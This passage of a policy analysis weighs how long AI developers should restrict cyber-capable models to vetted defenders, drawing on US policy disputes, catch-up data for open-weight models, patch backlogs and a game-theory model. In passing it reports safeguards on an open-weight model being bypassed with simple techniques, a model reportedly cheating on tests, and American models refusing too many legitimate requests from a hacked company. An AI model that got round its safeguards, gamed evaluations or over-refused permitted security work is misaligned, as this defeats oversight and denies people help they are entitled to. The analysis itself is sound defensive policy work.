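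In a 9 September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 groups from across the political spectrum, including Americans for Prosperity and Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that he might withhold some parts, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would entrench those companies. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), smaller and open-source developers had largely missed the August preview.

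Five senators sent the administration nine questions on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). They asked, among other things, how officials will distinguish between an isolated bypass, a flaw the developer can fix, and an ability too dangerous to release. That was the central dispute over Fable 5, and a published answer would let the next developer predict how the government will react.

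### Access for other countries

The order does not mention foreign governments. After the August meetings, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any would qualify as trusted partners. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework would stop developers from sharing models with other governments.

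Britain has kept some access. Nolan reports that its AI Security Institute tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. OpenAI also has partnerships with several allied governments. But Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies, so an American decision can interrupt this access without notice.

Allies still benefit when an American company patches software that the whole world uses. But American partners have little reason to search for flaws in products that only an ally's own hospitals or power companies run. With access to the model, the ally's national response team could search those products itself. The argument against admitting allied governments is that each additional copy of a model's findings could leak, a risk critics also raised about the EU's reporting rules.

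The letter from Senator Adam Schiff's office also warns that unpredictable access will push foreign customers towards Chinese models. It notes that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A share price can rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. The letter's better example is the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too many of its requests.

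### From October to December

The framework was still unpublished when Conner's article appeared on 13 October. By then the administration had turned to a voluntary accord, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes the accord's flexibility but objects that companies still do not know when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene.

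Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around 1 February 2027.

Officials told CAISI, the government's own AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November the unit, by then renamed, had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear political interference with its findings,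 while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

Several bills would put the rules into law. The FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian agency, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require independent audits and security tests. In October the Cato Institute still described such requirements as proposals.

On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitments listed in the article concern how companies monitor their models, and none sets a minimum time for defenders to use a new model before its public release.

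## How long a controlled window should last

A better-founded figure than the June order's 30 days would depend on how soon attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, how long repairs take, and how much the wait harms people without access. Tests published since April show fairly well how quickly other developers catch up.

### How soon rivals caught up

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted about three weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 30 April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had completed it in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks in AISI's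 advanced suite, and Mythos Preview 68.6%. These differences are too small to show that either model was better.

GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview. In the AI Security Institute's May results, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in three of 10 attempts, while the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six.

Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, although OpenAI's safeguards still applied. The more important date for attackers is when an open-weight model catches up, because they can remove its safeguards.

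AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months. On short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute has less confidence in the results from the longer attacks because it has only a few such tests. For most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to 10 months. XBOW, a security testing company, said GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos "if it had been released half a year earlier", as quoted in Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*.

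The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of 10 attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

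These averages may make Kimi K3 look safer than it is. A model that succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts on average has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, if the attempts are independent. A real attacker would get fewer attempts, because a failed one could set off an alarm.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on the same Chrome test, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They all work with Anthropic, which gains if its own restraint looks well judged and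 an open competitor looks reckless.

Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

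In a separate test on open-source code, Irregular also found that the model had recalled code from its training in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot an inserted flaw without really searching for it. Closed models do this too, so recall affects estimates of what any model can do to unfamiliar software more than the ranking of models.

This evidence suggests that if a developer has a lead like Anthropic's in April, another company may offer a similar model with safeguards within weeks, and a similar model without effective safeguards may follow in four to eight months.

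### The odds that a lead lasts

A developer must choose a window before it knows when an equally capable model will arrive. Suppose such a model has the same chance of appearing each day, and the average wait is 120 days. The chance that someone has caught up within d days is then 1 − e^(−d/120). The second row below uses an average of 210 days, the upper end of AISI's range.

| Average wait for an equal model | Lead gone after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
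|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 22% | 53% | 78% |
| 210 days | 13% | 35% | 58% |

Assuming a constant daily chance is convenient but not very realistic. A developer that starts copying a new model needs months to train its own, so the early risk should be lower than the table shows. But OpenAI was already developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced anything, and a rival in that position can appear with its own model at any time. The tests also cover only models that somebody has released or shown to testers, so they would miss an equal model held by an intelligence service, which would have no reason to announce it.

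### How long repairs take

Based on the figures reported earlier, a single flaw takes roughly three months to go from report to repair. Vendors on Google Project Zero's tracker closed their 2026 reports in a mean of 48 days, and organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully. The total is approximate because a mean and a median do not add up exactly, and half the organisations took longer than 43 days.

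If an open-weight model takes four months to catch up, a flaw that a partner finds on the first day of the window can be repaired in many places about a month before attackers have the same tool. A flaw found on day 60 has no such margin. So getting partners started immediately, without the weeks of waiting that Stenberg described at curl, may matter as much as extending the window by weeks.

The backlog for all flaws is far worse. Open-source maintainers would need nearly four years to clear Anthropic's reports at the known rate of about three patches a day, and about 21 new reports arrive daily. However, the patch count is probably too low, and some reports are recent or need no patch.

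Even if these errors meant that maintainers released three times as many patches as Anthropic knows of, or about 10 a day, the backlog would still grow. If half of the reports also needed no patch, maintainers would roughly keep up with new reports, but the existing backlog would remain. Maintainers would have to release about 71 patches a day for 90 days, some 22 times the known rate, to handle new reports and clear the 4,458 that have no known patch.

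These figures leave out Glasswing's partners, which repaired their own software much faster. They support only the conclusion that a developer cannot plan to end a window when everything is patched, because that may never happen. The developer could still wait for repairs to the most serious flaws in the most widely used programs.

### When another day stops being worth it

A developer should extend the window as long as one more day prevents more harm than it causes. An extra day prevents harm when defenders use it to finish a repair before attackers have the model. It causes harm by keeping the public from using the model and outsiders from checking the developer's claims. It also leaves in place flaws that excluded defenders, such as a small security company that looks after hospital software, would have found and fixed with access.

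In an invented example of the rule, a company gives a model to Folio's maker and similar firms, whose repairs on the first day avoid $10 million of later harm. The firms fix the worst flaws first, so the value of each further day of repairs halves every 30 days. The table gives the day the company should open access under three estimates of the daily cost of waiting.

| Cost of each day's delay | If the company would notice an equal model | If attackers may have one in secret |
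|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Day 100 | Day 73 |
| $2 million | Day 70 | Day 51 |
| $4 million | Day 40 | Day 29 |

In the middle column, the company plans to end the window on the day shown, but ends it immediately if an equal model appears without effective safeguards. If none appears, the company stops on the planned day because the remaining repairs have become less valuable than public access. The passing of time is not itself a reason to stop, because under the constant-chance assumption a rival is no more likely to appear tomorrow than it was on the first day.

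The right-hand column uses the 120-day average from above for a rival that the company cannot see. Each extra day then protects fewer people on average, because attackers are increasingly likely to have the capability already. A developer that mainly fears a foreign intelligence service should therefore choose a shorter window than one that mainly fears criminals waiting for the next open-weight release.

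Under the rule, strong safeguards shorten the best window because they reduce the harm from a public release. Admitting more defenders can justify a longer window because it makes each day less harmful and leads to more repairs, although a larger group is also more likely to leak. These effects are all hard to estimate, and Anthropic's announcements about Mythos Preview did not include such an estimate.

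### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues calculate the length of the window using a Stackelberg game, a mathematical model in which one player moves before the others. An AI lab commits to a release policy, and then a defender and an attacker, who both know the policy, compete over a small number of software flaws.

The game lasts 48 one-week rounds. The lab can give the new model to both sides at once, give it to the defender between one and 48 weeks early, or withhold it from both. A player without the new model uses the previous generation.

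The defender and the attacker each take one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Another ninth of users then installs the patch every week. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also skip the search and work out an exploit from the patch.

Each step except shipping can fail, and the player then has to try again. The chance of success depends on the AI model. The weekly chance of writing an exploit is 14% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview, while the chance of writing a patch rises only from 24% to 31%. A step with a 25% weekly chance of success takes four weeks on average, so we can add up the average waiting times for a single flaw.

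| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither, both use Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides speeds up the defender by three weeks and the attacker by more than four and a half. When only the defender has it, on average the patch comes out before the exploit is ready. Users then need nine more weeks to install the patch, so the attacker does some damage in every case.

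An attack on a flaw that nobody has patched does one unit of damage to the defender each week, and the damage shrinks as users install the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. A computer solves the game backwards. It finds the best moves in the final week, uses them to find the best moves in the week before, and continues until it reaches the start. The lab's payoff is the defender's result, including a small penalty for each action the defender takes, minus 0.05 units for every week the lab withholds the model from the attacker. The lab picks the policy with the highest payoff.

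Landolt and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender the same model. When they moved both from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's result barely changed. The defender gains from having a better model than the attacker, and a public release removes that advantage.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws present, the best policy was to give the defender the model 24 weeks early. This reduced attack frequency by about a fifth compared with a public release. The researchers repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four model upgrades, varying the success rates slightly each time. Some period of early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of the runs for each upgrade, and in 95% for Mythos Preview.

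### How far the result holds

The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody measured them. Landolt and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-5.1 different roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and had them estimate the rates from published test results and the developers' own reports. How much the five estimates disagreed determined how much the rates varied between draws.

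The five estimates come from copies of one model with the same training, so they probably share most of their errors, whereas five human experts might make different ones. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how a test score translates into a week of real work, all five estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and none of the draws will reveal it. The range of 80% to 95% therefore understates the uncertainty. The draws also varied only the success rates in the game, so the range is not the probability that early access is the right policy.

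Some of the game's rates can be compared with outside evidence. With Mythos Preview, the defender takes just under seven weeks from finding a flaw to shipping the patch, close to the 48-day mean on Project Zero's tracker. The attacker looks too slow, because the panel gave Mythos Preview a 29% chance per week of turning a patch into an exploit, while in Anthropic's Firefox tests the model sometimes needed only hours. However, this rate had the least influence on the game's outcome in the researchers' own sensitivity test.

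The researchers argue that the estimates affect the size of the defender's advantage but not whether early access helps. Within the game that is mostly right, but it follows almost directly from the rules. An attacker can hardly do more damage with a weaker model than with a stronger one, so some head start will be best whenever the penalty for delay is small enough. The researchers had no public data on the size of that penalty. They set it at 0.05, a value from the range in which the lab faces a real choice, and they acknowledge that the length of the window depends on it.

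The best length also depends heavily on how many flaws the game contains. For Mythos Preview, it is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. The researchers limited the game to three flaws because the calculation grows so quickly. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and there is no sound way to extend the result from two flaws to thousands.

Several other simplifications matter for a real release:

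- The attacker has to wait for this lab, because no other company can release an equal model.
- A public release gives the attacker the model's full abilities, without safeguards.
- A single defender can patch everything, so nobody is left outside the circle.
- The defender can see how far the attacker has got, which makes defence easier than it really is.
- The attacker cares only about doing damage and ignores its own costs, which makes attacks more frequent than they would be.

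The absence of rivals is the most serious of these. If the wait for an equal model averages 120 days, a fixed window of 168 days protects defenders for only about 90 days on average. For the rest of the window, the lab still bears the losses from delay, although attackers already have the capability it is withholding. Adding safeguards to the game would probably shorten the best window too, since a public release would then help attackers less. Landolt and colleagues leave both competition and safeguards for future work, and they present their result as a strategy without claiming a precise duration.

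### Dates, conditions and functions

Ee and Kraprayoon approach the problem through "differential access", a term that they and their colleagues introduced in a 2025 report. It means shaping access to AI to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. The report describes three levels of access. Developers promote low-risk capabilities to everyone, give riskier ones only to vetted users, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few selected defenders. The right level depends on how dangerous the capability is, how important the defender is, and how securely the defender can use it.

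These levels determine who gets access, but not when a capability should move to a less restrictive level. The 2025 report partly answers this with the 90-day norm for large software makers. It also says developers may prefer to promote a model to a less restrictive level once open models can do the same things.

No single developer sets the length of an adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available. A developer can decide only how much of that time defenders have access to its model. Ee and Kraprayoon warn that defenders can waste this time, and compare the danger to China's experience with COVID-19. China largely kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few vulnerable elderly people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended.

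The various rules would have ended the restrictions on Mythos Preview at very different times.

| Rule for ending the window | Date | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a public model with safeguards is about as good | 30 April | 23 |
| Anthropic's actual release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Landolt and colleagues' game with one flaw | 30 June | 84 |
| A fixed 90 days | 6 July | 90 |
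| An open-weight model matches its exploit writing in Anthropic's tests | August | 116 to 146 |
| Landolt and colleagues' game with two flaws | 22 September | 168 |
| Every reported open-source flaw has a known patch | Not by 2 November | More than 209 |

A fixed date lets partners plan their work and keeps the developer from quietly extending the window. But the developer has to choose the date before anyone knows how many flaws the model will find. Ninety days was a reasonable guess for Mythos Preview, since it roughly covers one round of repairs and would have ended before GLM-5.3 appeared. That is a single case, and other developers could catch up with the next model much sooner.

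A controlled window could end when an open-weight model can do what the restricted model does, or when safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can check the first condition more easily, but it is less suitable as the only rule because it could keep a useful model restricted for years if open-weight developers fell behind.

A developer could announce an end date at the start, end the window earlier if an equally capable model without effective safeguards appeared, and extend it only for a stated reason, such as a critical patch that needs two more weeks. Google's disclosure policy already works this way. An extension would need a maximum length, or the developer could postpone the end date indefinitely.

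The developer can also release a model's capabilities at different times. It could first offer code review and patch writing to everyone, then the search for flaws, and exploit writing last. OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's Claude Security already work partly this way. The stopping rule then applies to each function separately. Patch writing helps attackers relatively little, so the case for delaying it is weak. Exploit writing is more useful to attackers and most defenders need it less, so a longer delay hinders defenders less and prevents more harm.

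Rolling release by function also has limits. A flaw that a model finds for a defender is also the first step of an attack, and an attacker can divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. Boundaries strict enough to prevent this will block many legitimate requests. The method works only while the developer itself runs the model. In biology, where even a very fast vaccine took 11 months, some functions might stay restricted for years.

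### Flaws that keep coming

A deeper objection to any of these schedules is that a model and its successors can keep finding flaws after the window closes. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or about 143 days, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that pace, a much stronger model could be ready before a 168-day window for the current one had closed, and defenders would repeatedly face a new emergency before they had finished dealing with the last.

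One reply is that the supply of serious flaws can still shrink, as it seems to have done in OpenBSD and curl. There is much less reason to expect this in neglected software or old industrial systems that nobody updates.

Defenders can also use a window to change how they work, and those changes remain useful after the model is public. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. Each cost roughly $1,000 and required only one click from the victim. Searching early for old flaws would not have prevented this, because the fixes themselves revealed the flaws. If Mozilla shortened the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, attackers would have less time to exploit every later fix, whichever model found the flaw.

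Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to organise this kind of preparation, on the model of the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. Officials would first choose which defenders need help most, giving priority to energy, water, transport and communications. Developers and security companies would then turn the models into tools that a water company can run, and test them on digital copies of its control systems. Finally, engineers would install the tools at organisations that cannot hire their own engineers. An existing US programme is spending more than $40 million on automated tools to find and patch security flaws in hospitals. Designing, testing and installing such tools would probably take longer than any window in the table, so a single window would leave time for a start at most.

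The remaining reply is to repeat the head start with each new model, so that defenders always have a newer one than attackers. This follows most directly from Landolt and colleagues' game. But every leading developer would have to stage its releases, because a rival that released an equally capable model to everyone would remove the advantage. Repeating the head start would also make a temporary inequality permanent. A hospital or small security company without early access would always be a generation behind the chosen defenders, and sometimes no better equipped than its attackers.

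Developers and governments could measure whether a controlled window has led to useful preparation. If it has, defenders should take fewer days to install a fix after a flaw is reported at the end of the window than at the beginning. The available figures are not encouraging. Vendors fix flaws reported by Project Zero only slightly faster than they did in 2021, and for most flaws the project's tracker doesn't record when the fix reached users.
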